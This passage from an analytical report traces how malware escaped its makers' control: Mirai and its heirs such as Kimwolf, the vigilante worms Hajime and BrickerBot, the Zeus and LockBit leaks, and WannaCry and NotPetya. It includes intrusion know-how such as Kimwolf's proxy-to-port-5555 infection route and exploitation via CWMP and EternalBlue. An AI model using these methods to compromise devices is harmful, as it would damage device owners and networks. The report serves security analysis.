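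Jha had been using this method himself, sending hosting companies complaints about servers that controlled Qbot botnets. When one of them, Frantech, ignored him, he attacked it with Mirai until its owner shut down the server. On 28 September, he contacted Coelho to congratulate him. "im not even mad", he wrote, adding that nobody had ever done that to his command server.

### The release

Two days later Jha, posting as "Anna-senpai", published Mirai's source code on Hack Forums. In the thread's title, he called the botnet the "world's largest". The release included the client that ran on infected devices, the loader and the command server. Anyone who could rent a few servers and follow instructions now had nearly everything needed to start a botnet.

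In the post, Jha wrote that he had never planned to stay in the DDoS business for long, and that it was time to get out because "I made my money, there's lots of eyes looking at IOT now". He said he used to get up to 380,000 bots through Telnet alone, but that internet providers had been cleaning up since the attack on Krebs and the maximum was now about 300,000 "and dropping".

The count of 380,000 is somewhat higher than the researchers' figure for 21 September, though not implausible. They also found signs that some providers took action. Between 21 September and the end of February, the number of bots at Telefónica Colombia, which had the most, fell by 98.5 per cent. The researchers can't tell how much of that drop happened before 30 September.

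### Why he published it

Krebs suggested a motive the next day. Malware authors often publish their code when investigators get close, so that possessing it no longer marks them out as its authors. Jha later admitted to this. The plea agreement states that he posted the code "to create plausible deniability" in case the police found it on the group's computers. It also states that he securely erased the virtual machine on which he had run Mirai. (It dates both acts to September and October 2017, evidently a slip for 2016.)

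Prosecutors draft such agreements, and defendants sign them to get a better deal. But the admission made Jha look worse, because it meant he had released the code to try to conceal evidence. Unlike the post, it also explains why he gave the program to his competitors when he could have left the business by switching off his servers and deleting his files.

Pressure from investigators explains the timing of the release. The attack on Krebs, a well-connected journalist, had made Mirai famous and given him a personal reason to find its authors. The code may also have seemed less worth keeping because the botnet was shrinking and had lost its command server. Vanity may have been another motive, since Coelho described Jha as someone who liked to be praised for his knowledge, but the court documents do not mention it.

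The claim that Jha was getting out is only partly true, because he moved to a less conspicuous use of botnets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*, he and Norman infected over 100,000 devices, mostly in the United States, between December 2016 and February 2017. They used this new botnet mainly for click fraud, in which bots pretend to be people clicking on advertisements. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) put the proceeds at about 200 bitcoins, then worth over $180,000.

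Releasing the code had mixed results as a way of avoiding blame. Krebs identified Jha and White in January 2017 from evidence that had little to do with who possessed the code, such as reused nicknames and the programming languages Jha listed in two places. Publication may have helped expose Jha. A few weeks after the chat with Coelho, Coelho's business partner noticed that parts of Mirai resembled code Jha had earlier posted online under another nickname.

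But the release did make it harder to tell who was behind later attacks. Thiessen and O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that the code was already public when the October attack on the company Dyn made Twitter and Netflix unreachable, so prosecutors did not believe the three men had carried it out.

### What the authors could not take back

Until 30 September, the authors could have ended Mirai. They alone held the source code, and new infections depended on their servers. They chose to rent bots to strangers and accepted the resulting damage, but they could refuse a customer or block a target.

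Once Mirai's source code was public, its authors could no longer control how others used it. Anyone who had downloaded the code could run a separate botnet with their own servers and targets, and deleting the post would not have removed those copies. A digital signature like Conficker's would not have helped either, because anyone with the source code could have inserted their own key and infected new devices.

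Publishing the code also hurt the authors' own botnet. New Mirai botnets competed for the same devices, and the published program killed competing infections, including other versions of Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated the botnets' relative sizes from how often devices at a large US internet provider looked up the names of their command servers. By this measure, the original botnet was the largest in late September and early October, but newer ones overtook it in mid-October.

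White told Greenberg that he watched the news of the Dyn attack in awe at how completely Mirai had escaped their control. He may not have expected an attack of that size, but he knew from Qbot what happened to botnet code once it was public.

### Guilty pleas and sentences

The three men pleaded guilty in Alaska on 8 December 2017 to conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which Morris had been convicted. Jha and Norman also admitted their roles in the click-fraud botnet. Each charge carried up to five years in prison.

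Prosecutors did not charge Mirai's three authors with what strangers later did with the code. The provision they used requires an intention to cause damage, unlike the rule applied to Morris, and they would have had trouble proving that the authors intended any particular attack. The conspiracy charged against Jha ended on 4 October 2016, four days after the release, and the charge lists the publication only as a step to hide evidence.

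Federal guidelines recommended 18 to 24 months in prison for White and up to three years for the other two, according to Tripwire, a security company. But the men had started working for the FBI before they were charged. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government’s Motion for Downward Departure Pursuant to U.S.S.G. § 5K1.1* (2018), prosecutors estimated this work at well over 1,000 hours and asked the judge to reduce the sentences by 85 per cent. The three had helped weaken a new kind of DDoS attack within weeks of its appearance in March 2018, and had offered to meet suspects and secretly record them. They had also written programs that sorted sinkhole records from Kelihos, a spam botnet, so that internet providers could warn the owners of infected computers.

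On 18 September 2018, the judge sentenced each of them to five years of probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution and keep cooperating with the FBI. In October, a New Jersey court gave Jha a heavier penalty for a separate series of DDoS attacks on Rutgers University, where he had been a student. It ordered him to pay $8.6 million and spend six months confined to his home, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacker Who Launched Attacks On Rutgers University Ordered To Pay $8.6m*.

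## What others did with Mirai and other leaked criminal code

Three days after Mirai's release, a new botnet built from its code was running, according to the American network company Level 3, cited in Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016). Its operators had mixed in parts of Gafgyt, an older program for the same devices that White had known as Qbot. Level 3 also traced another new Mirai botnet to a domain linked to a Gafgyt command server from August, so some of the first people to use the code were experienced operators switching tools.

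### More operators, mostly the same devices

Level 3 counted 213,000 infected devices before the release and 493,000 two weeks later. The network telescope used by Antonakakis and colleagues gives less support for a doubling that early, because it recorded its peak of 600,000 about six weeks after Level 3's second count. The two sources also differ on where the bots were. Level 3 placed 29 per cent in the United States, which was not among the telescope's ten most infected countries on 21 September. Level 3 probably saw American traffic better than other traffic, which may also have affected its total.

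A doubling would also be surprising because the first copies attacked the same kinds of device as the original. In the growth equation, dividing the bots among more operators changes neither b nor N. The total number of bots should rise only if the new operators find another way to infect devices or remove a bottleneck, such as an overloaded loader.

The number of botnets grew. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 Mirai samples, some of them caught with decoy devices, and extracted the addresses of the command servers. They grouped servers that had shared a domain name or an address, which produced 33 groups with no infrastructure in common. The smallest group had a single server, and the largest had 112 domain names.

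There were probably fewer operators than groups. *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, by team member Bursztein, points out that several groups attacked the same Minecraft servers, so the same people may have run them. But the researchers could only find botnets whose samples they had caught, so they may have missed others.

Most of the newcomers stayed small, judging by lookups of their command domains at a large US internet provider. On their peak days, the largest botnet's domains received 61,440 lookups, the original's 58,335 and the third-largest's 36,378. The fourth-largest never reached 10,000 in a day. Programming effort did not explain which botnets succeeded. Samples from the largest showed no development, while a botnet whose operators kept adding passwords ranked 19th of 33.

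The operators also fought each other. Each copy of Mirai removed rival malware from its device, and operators used their bots to flood other people's command servers. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of 484 command server addresses. One operator ordered an attack on every address on the internet, which probably achieved little because the traffic was spread over four billion addresses.

### Dyn

Dyn, a company in New Hampshire, ran name servers, which translate a name such as twitter.com into a numerical address. If a site's name servers don't respond, browsers can't find the site, even if the site itself is working.

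On 21 October 2016, a group with its own Mirai variant attacked Dyn's name servers. One member, a minor at the time, pleaded guilty four years later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* says the group wanted to take Sony's PlayStation Network offline for a sustained period. Antonakakis and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from the attack commands, because every targeted Dyn address belonged to a name server for PlayStation.

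Dyn also served many other companies, and Twitter, Amazon, PayPal and Southern New Hampshire University became unreachable or worked only intermittently for several hours. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue.

The attackers kept command of their bots throughout but lost control of the damage, because they could not attack PlayStation's name servers without also disrupting whatever else depended on Dyn.

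The attackers may not have foreseen the wider outage, but they continued after they must have known about it. They issued 23 attack commands between 11:07 and 16:55 UTC. Most of the early attacks lasted only 25 seconds, but floods of one hour and five hours followed. At 22:17, when the outage had been in the news for most of the day, they ordered the botnet to attack Dyn and PlayStation again, this time for ten hours.

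### Liberia and Deutsche Telekom

Daniel Kaye, a British hacker who sold his services online, ran the third-largest botnet. He later admitted that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitors. His botnet attacked one of them, Lonestar Cell, 616 times between 31 October 2016 and 8 February 2017, more than any other Mirai target. Some news reports said the attacks had cut off all of Liberia, but others disputed this, and Antonakakis and colleagues had no data to settle it.

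Kaye tried to enlarge his botnet with a second method of infection. Many internet providers manage their customers' routers remotely through a protocol called CWMP, and the routers accept these connections on port 7547. Some models would run a command hidden in a request to change their settings. On 26 November, Kaye's bots began sending such requests to random addresses, and about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany lost their connections.

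Accounts differ on what happened inside the routers. Bursztein writes that a "buggy version of Mirai" compromised them and knocked them offline while trying to infect them. But Ralf-Philipp Weinmann of the security firm Comsecuris tested one of the affected models and found that it did not run Linux, which Mirai needs, so the hidden command had no effect. He found that a different fault made the router stop passing on its owner's traffic after repeated requests on port 7547. By his account, the routers failed because so many bots kept trying to infect them, and none of the routers could have joined the botnet.

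Weinmann's explanation is more convincing because it is based on a test of the device. It also fits the telescope data. Antonakakis and colleagues name two European networks as newcomers among the most infected, Eircom in Ireland and TalkTalk in Britain.

Kaye told the German court that he had only wanted to control the routers silently and had never meant them to stop working. As a defendant he had a motive to say this, but it is probably true, because a router without a connection is useless in a DDoS attack and the outage brought a police investigation and a quick patch. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers automatically, although some may have needed a restart first.

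Kaye could have tested his code on a few common routers beforehand, but not on every model that a random scan of the internet would reach. British police arrested him in February 2017. A German court gave him a suspended sentence of about a year and a half, and a British court later sentenced him to 32 months in prison for the attacks on Lonestar.

### From Satori to Evooo1Bot

Later variants kept much of Mirai's code but replaced its list of factory passwords, which became less useful after owners and providers started closing Telnet. Satori, which spread in late 2017, exploited a flaw in a Huawei home router without needing a password. SecurityWeek's *Mirai Variants Continue to Spawn in Vulnerable IoT Ecosystem* cites a count of hundreds of thousands of attempts against that router.

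SecurityWeek also describes three variants from 2018:

- JenX took the scanning out of the bots and gave it to a separate system. Its operator used it against players of a Grand Theft Auto game.
- OMG added a proxy server, so that its operator could send any traffic through an infected device and make it appear to come from the owner's home.
- Wicked broke into Netgear routers and video recorders through known flaws and then downloaded another bot. Its code pointed to a botnet called Sora, but it actually installed one called Omni, and the same person seems to have written all of them.

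Unlike the other botnets, JenX had bots that could not spread by themselves, so its operator had more control over its growth than Mirai's creators had over Mirai's. The operator apparently did not want a particularly large botnet.

Nobody knows exactly how many Mirai variants exist, partly because "variant" can mean a new program or just a new password list. *Tracking Mirai variants*, a 2018 conference paper, notes that the industry has no standard for sorting samples. The paper sorts them by features such as the configuration, the encryption key and the command server's address.

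Some of the people involved stayed in the botnet business for years. US prosecutors charged several men over Satori and related botnets, and one of them, Kenneth Schuchman, was sentenced to 13 months in prison in 2020. Several sources told KrebsOnSecurity (2020) that another of the accused was mainly responsible for the attack on Dyn.

Newer variants can also survive a restart, which used to clean a device and was one of Mirai's main weaknesses. The security firm ELLIO analysed one with six ways of starting itself again, any one of which is enough. Surviving restarts lowers c, the rate of removal in the growth equation. The same program looks for three rival Mirai families by name and 11 specific programs by their digital fingerprints, and kills any it finds.

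The security firm Fortinet described a botnet called Evooo1Bot in August 2026. According to Fortinet's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), the botnet reuses Mirai's DDoS attack code, but its makers added encrypted communication, a password sniffer and a proxy module. It breaks in through at least ten known flaws, the oldest from 2007. Poireault (2026) highlights the proxies in the headline *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*. OMG had introduced this feature eight years earlier.

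### How Kimwolf reached devices behind home routers

The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026 also derive from Mirai. Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and infected routers, cameras and video recorders. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), Aisuru's operators used it in October 2025 to start Kimwolf, a variant for Android devices such as cheap TV boxes.

Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* calls Aisuru "Mirai-derived". The best evidence on Kimwolf comes from Peterson (2026), *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*. Elliott Peterson, now a Defense Department investigator, led the FBI's investigation of Mirai and has examined source code from one of Kimwolf's command servers. He describes Kimwolf as built on, or evolved from, the code that Jha published, but the method that made Kimwolf so large was new.

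Mirai could only infect devices that accepted connections from the internet, and most household devices sit behind a router that blocks such connections. Kimwolf got past the router using residential proxies, which are services that send their customers' traffic through other people's home connections, often with software hidden in a free app or installed on a TV box at the factory.

Nokia Deepfield (2026), the network security arm of Nokia, describes how an attacker can infect TV boxes through a proxy service. The attacker buys access to the service and asks it to connect to a domain he controls, which points to 0.0.0.0, an address that a device takes to mean itself. The TV box relaying the request therefore connects to itself on port 5555, where many boxes run a debugging service that accepts commands without a password. The attacker uses this service to install the bot without having to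 scan the internet.

Nokia's *Breaking a botnet DDoS "Enigma" code* cites an estimate of 1.8 million devices for Kimwolf. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) gives over three million for Aisuru, Kimwolf and two related botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, combined. Peterson's affidavit includes a draft email, supposedly from Kimwolf's operator, that claims 36.6 million, but no other figure in the evidence is close to that.

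### Damage to providers and to the operators' own business

The largest attack that Nokia Deepfield lists, in October 2025, reached 33 terabits a second, about fifty times the size of the 2016 attack on KrebsOnSecurity. Aisuru's attacks often stayed at their peak for only 30 to 70 seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet*.

Floods of this size also harm the networks they start from, even when the attacker isn't targeting a provider. According to SC Media, Steven Ferguson of the security company Global Secure Layer had seen 500 gigabits a second leave the American provider Comcast alone. He said this much outgoing traffic would congest other services during an attack. ThaiCERT, relaying a report on Aisuru, says the botnet could send over four billion packets a second and crash processing cards in large network routers. Akamai reports that the attacks can seriously degrade service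 for providers and their customers.

The attacks also interfered with the operators' income. By October 2025, Aisuru's operators were renting out infected devices as proxies, a quieter and more lucrative business, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Tag Archives*. In January 2026, an account that Peterson attributes to Kimwolf's main operator complained that "everytime someone sends an attack the proxies go to shit". The account's owner was thinking of removing the DDoS functions. Peterson explains that attacks overload the infected devices and make them unresponsive, which he calls a common problem with Mirai variants. Kimwolf's operator sold access to other criminals, so customers who paid for attacks made the proxies worse for other customers.

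### Police action in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged an Oregon man with running a botnet called Rapper Bot. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) presented the case as part of Operation PowerOFF, an international campaign against DDoS-for-hire services. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* reports that after a US takedown that month, other botnets recruited the abandoned devices within days.

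Disrupting Aisuru and Kimwolf took longer. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) reported in January that Lumen, another American network company, had blocked traffic to over 550 of the botnets' command servers in four months. That month, the security firm Synthient disclosed the flaw in proxy services that Kimwolf was exploiting. This slowed Kimwolf down, but KrebsOnSecurity noted that other botnets then used the same method. Their operators could do this without Kimwolf's source code because they only needed to understand how the method worked.

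On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized domains and servers belonging to the four botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. By then, Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid 90,000 and Kimwolf 25,000. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, on 20 May. US prosecutors accuse him of being one of Kimwolf's main administrators. In an earlier interview with Krebs, Butler had denied any involvement.

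Sources disagree about what happened to Kimwolf afterwards. In May, experts told Peterson that it was running again, receiving orders through the anonymity network Tor and launching attacks of a few terabits a second. In June, Nokia's *One year later* (2026) described it as inactive and said it had broken up into more than 20 competing botnets. Both accounts could be partly right, since a much smaller Kimwolf might look like one botnet among many.

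Nokia says more than two dozen other groups are now exploiting the same flaw as Kimwolf's operators, so many of the new botnets may have no connection with Kimwolf. That makes it slightly misleading to describe Kimwolf as "broken up". The groups are competing for the same devices, as Mirai's first imitators did in 2016, and this has shrunk the typical botnet behind an attack from hundreds of thousands of devices to between 20,000 and 30,000.

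Nokia also reports that the number of devices taking part in DDoS attacks each day rose over a year from about one million to between eight and nine million. Because the increase covers the whole year, it doesn't show what effect the March operation had. Nokia sells protection against such attacks and benefits from reporting large numbers, but it also took part in the takedown and had little reason to understate the takedown's success.

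Censys found that 9 per cent of Aisuru's known command servers stayed active after the operation. But within four months, the number of reported servers was more than double what it had been before the operation. These figures come from a public database that anyone can contribute to, and Censys warns against treating them as exact.

The botnets were also designed to be hard to shut down. Nokia's researchers linked Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid, Mossad and a fifth botnet, Cecilio, through shared passwords, servers and a modified encryption method, but found that each received its orders in a different way. One kept the addresses of its command servers on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger. Only the holder of a secret key can change such an entry, so defenders can't seize it as they would a domain name.

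Internet providers can still block the connection between bots and their command servers. When a Latin American provider started doing this in May 2026, its outgoing attack traffic immediately fell by about a terabit a second, although the devices remained infected.

### Hajime and BrickerBot

Two anonymous programmers had already tried to deal with the vulnerable devices directly. Researchers at Rapidity Networks discovered the first program, Hajime, in October 2016, within a week of Mirai's release. It spread through Telnet with factory passwords, as Mirai did, then blocked the ports that Mirai and its variants used to get in. It had no attack functions, and it displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems".

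Hajime's bots passed updates to each other through a peer-to-peer network and accepted only those with the author's digital signature, much like Conficker's. In April 2017, the security firm Kaspersky estimated that Hajime was running on about 300,000 devices. It kept other malware out by closing ports, but restarting a device removed Hajime and reopened them. Owners also had to trust a stranger who could have added an attack function at any time.

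In the spring of 2017, the security firm Radware found BrickerBot, malware that logged in to poorly protected devices, overwrote their storage and cut their connections, so that many never worked again. Its author, who called himself Janit0r, said he wanted to remove devices that criminals would otherwise use. When he announced his retirement in December 2017, he claimed to have disabled over ten million devices, but nobody has been able to confirm that number.

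BrickerBot reduced the number of vulnerable devices by destroying them, and a destroyed device can't join a later botnet unless somebody repairs it. But the owners lost the use of their devices. Janit0r, the person behind BrickerBot, claimed responsibility for an outage in India in July 2017 in which about 60,000 modems failed. He could not know what a device was being used for when he destroyed it, or whether someone depended on it to call for help.

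It is hard to measure whether Hajime or BrickerBot helped, because several things happened at once. The number of Mirai bots fell sharply between November 2016 and February 2017, when Hajime was active but before anyone had discovered BrickerBot. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute much of the fall to Deutsche Telekom's patch and to action by other providers. Hajime may have contributed by occupying devices. In the longer run, neither program made a visible difference. Satori was spreading the month Janit0r retired, and manufacturers kept selling devices with the same weaknesses. In July 2026, Censys still found more than 500,000 machines running Boa, a web server program whose developers abandoned it in 2005.

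### Zeus and the LockBit builder

Jha chose to publish Mirai. In two other well-known cases, the code seems to have got out against its owners' wishes.

Zeus stole online banking passwords from Windows computers, and its author sold it to other criminals for thousands of dollars. In May 2011, its source code began circulating freely. A modified version called Ice IX was on sale within months, followed by Citadel, whose makers offered technical support and let customers vote on new features. In June 2013, Microsoft and its partners disrupted more than 1,400 botnets that used Citadel.

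That is far more than the 33 groups found for Mirai, but the comparison is unfair. Zeus was a kit, and each buyer set up his own botnet, so hundreds of Zeus botnets already existed before the leak. The leak mainly changed who could alter the program and who got paid for it. Zeus's author went on to run GameOver Zeus, a new version with a peer-to-peer network, and kept its code to himself.

LockBit was a ransomware gang whose program encrypted victims' files so that the gang could demand money to restore them. Other criminals carried out most of the attacks and paid the gang a share of the ransom, usually 20 per cent. In September 2022, somebody published the builder for version 3.0, and the gang blamed a disgruntled developer. The builder was a finished tool rather than source code. It let the user choose settings and then produced a new encryption program and the matching decryption program.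 Anyone who had it could attack victims with LockBit's software and keep the whole ransom.

A gang called Bl00dy was using the leaked LockBit builder within about a week of the leak. In 2023, Kaspersky examined 396 LockBit samples and found that 312 came from the leaked builders. The name LockBit did not appear in 77 of the 396, so some users wanted the software without the brand. The number of samples is a poor measure of the number of groups, since one group can produce a new sample for every victim. The LockBit gang itself kept operating until police seized its servers in February 2024, and it tried to return within days.

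Mirai is therefore fairly typical in how quickly strangers used the code and how little its owners could do about it. White's earlier program, Gafgyt, followed the same course, and Softpedia wrote in 2016 that it already had hundreds of versions. The owners' intentions made little difference once the code was out. But Mirai's authors lost their lead to newcomers within weeks, while LockBit and Zeus's author continued for years. One likely reason is that Mirai's copies competed for the same exposed devices and deleted each other, whereas a ransomware group with a leaked builder can look for victims that nobody else has attacked.

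These programs were all successful before they leaked, which is why people wanted them and why researchers counted the results. Leaked code that nobody found useful would have left few traces, so these cases can't show how often a leak leads to successors.

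## WannaCry and NotPetya: worms that spread past their makers' aims

The two large worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, probably came from states rather than criminals. The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes WannaCry to a hacking team backed by North Korea. The department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) attributes NotPetya to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. This report covers the two worms alongside Conficker and Mirai because WannaCry demanded ransoms, as a criminal gang would, and because the operators of both worms failed to control them despite having far more staff and money than Jha or Kaye. Both worms also relied on leaked code, in this case from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

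### How the NSA lost its exploits

The NSA had built EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in SMB, the Windows file-sharing system. Like Conficker's exploit, it let an attacker run code on another computer without a password or any action by the user. The agency kept the flaw secret so that it could use the exploit.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers claimed to have broken into the Equation Group, a hacking unit linked to the NSA. According to EuRepoC (2023), a European research project on cyber incidents, the group offered the stolen tools to the highest bidder. On 8 January 2017 it advertised another batch, and emptywheel's *In Media Res* (2018) notes that the NSA knew this batch included the SMB exploit, EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch for it on 14 March, so the NSA had probably warned the company. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

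The US Department of Justice traced the events after the leak in its affidavit against Park Jin Hyok, the North Korean programmer it charged over WannaCry. RiskSense, a security company, analysed the exploit and on 9 May published its own source code for it so that testers could check their clients' computers. WannaCry appeared three days later, probably containing some of that code. Someone using a North Korean internet address had visited the RiskSense researcher's blog on five days since 23 April, including the day of the attack. NotPetya followed on 27 June.

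Like Jha, the NSA could not get its code back. It could only influence how many machines remained vulnerable, and patching reduced that number slowly. Microsoft's March patch did not cover Windows XP, which the company no longer supported. Millions of computers remained unpatched even after WannaCry, according to a university case study (Columbia SIPA, 2022). Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

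### How WannaCry spread

WannaCry had existed since February 2017 without attracting much notice. The early versions encrypted files and demanded bitcoin much as the later one did, but they relied on stolen passwords to spread and could do so only inside a network the attackers had already broken into. According to the US Department of Justice, they had relatively few victims.

The programmers added EternalBlue to the May version and let each copy find its own targets. A copy tried every address on its local network and infected any vulnerable computer. It also tried random addresses on the internet, and when one answered, it tried the neighbouring addresses, which often belonged to the same organization. After the first infection, the operators apparently did not choose any victims.

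The WannaCry outbreak began at about 8:00 UTC on Friday 12 May 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI report, cites a doubling time of about 1.2 hours, close to Mirai's initial 75 minutes, and about 230,000 infections in roughly seven hours. At that rate, an outbreak grows only 57-fold in seven hours, so the worm must have started on several thousand machines or spread faster at first. Columbia SIPA's rate of up to 10,000 computers an hour is too low to produce 230,000 infections in that time.

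In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services. It infected at least 37 of them, while others disconnected their systems as a precaution. The NHS cancelled 6,912 appointments over the following week but reported no harm to patients.

### The domain that stopped it

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British malware analyst, stopped most of the spread that afternoon without realizing it. He describes what happened in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), published under his online name, MalwareTech. When he ran a sample of the worm, it tried to contact an unregistered domain. He bought the domain, for £8.50 according to TechCentral, and pointed it at a sinkhole. He had registered several thousand malware domains in the previous year and assumed that this one was meant for a command server.

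Each new copy of WannaCry tried to connect to the domain before doing anything else. If the connection succeeded, the copy shut down; otherwise, it encrypted the computer's files and looked for more victims. Once the domain was online, most new copies therefore stopped as soon as they started.

Hutchins took hours to learn that registering the domain had stopped the worm. An analyst at another company could not get the same sample to run, and nobody knew why. That evening, an employee told Hutchins that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Another researcher had concluded the opposite, so Hutchins ran the worm twice on a test machine. It did nothing while the domain was reachable but encrypted his files when he blocked the domain, and he jumped around the room with relief.

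He was lucky with the timing, but Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that analysts register such domains so often that somebody was bound to register this one.

The domain then had to stay online. Pixel Envy's *WannaCry, Two Years Later* quotes an account of how Hutchins and a colleague defended it against DDoS attacks from a Mirai botnet. French police seized two of their servers, mistakenly believing that the domain was helping the worm. Some firewall operators and internet providers may have made the same mistake and blocked the domain, which would have let WannaCry continue on the networks they were trying to protect. Hutchins also warned the next day that WannaCry's operators could still delete the check and release the worm again.

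### Why the check was there

WannaCry's creators may have wanted a way to stop the worm if something went wrong. Hutchins thought it more likely that they were trying to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every request for a domain, even one that doesn't exist. Malware can be written to shut down if it gets an answer from an unregistered domain, because the answer suggests that somebody is studying it.

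Necurs, another piece of malware, already checked for sandboxes by looking up five random domain names and seeing whether they all led to the same address. WannaCry used a single fixed name, so when Hutchins registered it, every copy that reached the domain behaved as if it were in a sandbox.

His explanation seems more plausible. It requires only a careless version of a known technique, whereas a deliberate kill switch that anyone could use would have been an odd choice. The operators also don't seem to have used it, even after the worm spread to hospitals around the world. But an unfinished worm might well contain a crude off switch for testing, so the other theory remains possible.

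### A ransom that earned little

Ransomware usually gives each victim a separate Bitcoin address, which lets the operator see who has paid and send that victim the right key. Hutchins told the podcast Darknet Diaries in 2025 that a bug had left WannaCry with about three addresses for all its victims. The US Department of Justice likewise found no automatic way to match a payment with a victim's key. A few victims reportedly recovered their files, but only after contacting the operators and proving they had paid.

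Analysts quickly warned the public not to pay. By early August 2017, about 330 victims had paid a total of just over $140,000. That is roughly one payment for every 700 infected machines, and about 60 cents per machine. Jha and Norman made more from click fraud with a botnet less than half the size.

Checking payments by hand might have worked for the few victims of the earlier versions, but it could not have handled 230,000 machines, even if far more people had been willing to pay. The worm therefore made less money than its reach would suggest, and its spread drew the attention of police and intelligence agencies in many countries.

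Hutchins also told Darknet Diaries that WannaCry may have been unfinished and escaped by accident, which would mean the operators lost control of it before they had decided to use it. The payment bug fits this account, and so does RiskSense's code, which was only three days old. But the operators also had a good reason to hurry, because the patch had been available since March and the number of vulnerable machines was falling. They had also been using much of the ransomware itself for months. A rushed release explains the evidence about as well as an accidental one.

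### How NotPetya got into company networks

NotPetya's operators chose their first victims much more carefully. They targeted companies that sent tax information to the government through M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program.

The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), describes the operation in detail, though no court has tested the charges at trial. It alleges that GRU officers tampered with M.E.Doc updates in April, May and June 2017. The April update collected the official registration numbers of the organizations using the program, so the officers could identify them. On 27 June, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, the officers redirected computers that requested updates to their own server in France, which delivered NotPetya from 12:14 to 15:31 Moscow time.

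On an infected machine, NotPetya looked for other computers on the same network, stole passwords with a tool called Mimikatz, and used them to copy itself to those computers and run there. If this failed, it tried EternalBlue and another leaked NSA exploit, EternalRomance. Columbia SIPA emphasizes the password theft because it let the worm infect computers that had Microsoft's patch, which closed the flaw in SMB but could not stop a login with a valid password. One infected machine with an administrator's password on it could be enough for the worm to spread across a whole network.

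NotPetya then encrypted files, restarted the computer and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. It looked like an existing type of ransomware called Petya, but unlike Petya's operators, NotPetya's could not restore a victim's files. Prosecutors call the ransom demand a ruse. Vice's *NotPetya Ushered In a New Era of Malware* describes it as a wiper, a program that destroys data, and reports that most of the companies affected lost all their Windows systems.

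NotPetya also limited its own spread by destroying machines, because a computer that no longer worked could not infect others. It spread through connected networks rather than searching the internet for victims as WannaCry did, so it stopped when it ran out of computers it could reach.

### Why the damage reached other countries

Many of those networks crossed borders. According to Halstead and Righetti, the Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation. From there, NotPetya came close to wiping all of Maersk's data. One backup server with the company's central list of users and computers survived because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline shortly before the attack.

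NotPetya infected Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, through a connection to another organization's network. The group's first computer went down two hours and nine minutes after the French server began delivering the worm, and the group lost access to cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. The operators stopped the deliveries about an hour after the group's first infection, but copies inside other networks were already spreading without the server, and NotPetya, unlike Mirai, had no central loader that its operators could switch off.

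The worm also hit Russian companies, including the state-controlled oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. They may have had connections to infected networks in Ukraine. Tom Johansmeyer, an insurance researcher writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, estimates the damage in Russia at about $245 million. He started with the losses of Maersk and the American drug company Merck as a share of revenue, applied that share to Rosneft and Sberbank, and took 20 per cent of the result because neither Russian company had suffered much disruption. He admits that the 20 per cent is arbitrary, so the exact figure is unreliable, but his estimate suggests that the damage was small for a country of Russia's size.

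### What the two worms cost

The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost is $10 billion worldwide. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article accounts for $4.9 billion of this, including $1.7 billion at Merck, $1 billion at the delivery company FedEx and up to $560 million in Ukraine. US prosecutors gave about $400 million for FedEx and over $500 million for an unnamed drug company that is evidently Merck. They counted the companies' spending on response and recovery, so the article's higher figures probably include more lost business.

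Halstead and Righetti found only one study of NotPetya's total cost that explained its method, by Crosignani and colleagues. Crosignani and colleagues added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. They then compared businesses further down those companies' supply chains with similar businesses without that connection, and found $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The estimate may be too high, because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out Ukrainian companies and all governments.

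As a check, Halstead and Righetti began with a Ukrainian minister's claim that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5 per cent of its GDP. They divided this by the estimated number of infected machines and adjusted the cost per machine for each country's income. This gave a worldwide total of only $2.6 billion. They trusted the study more than the minister's figure and settled on about $10 billion.

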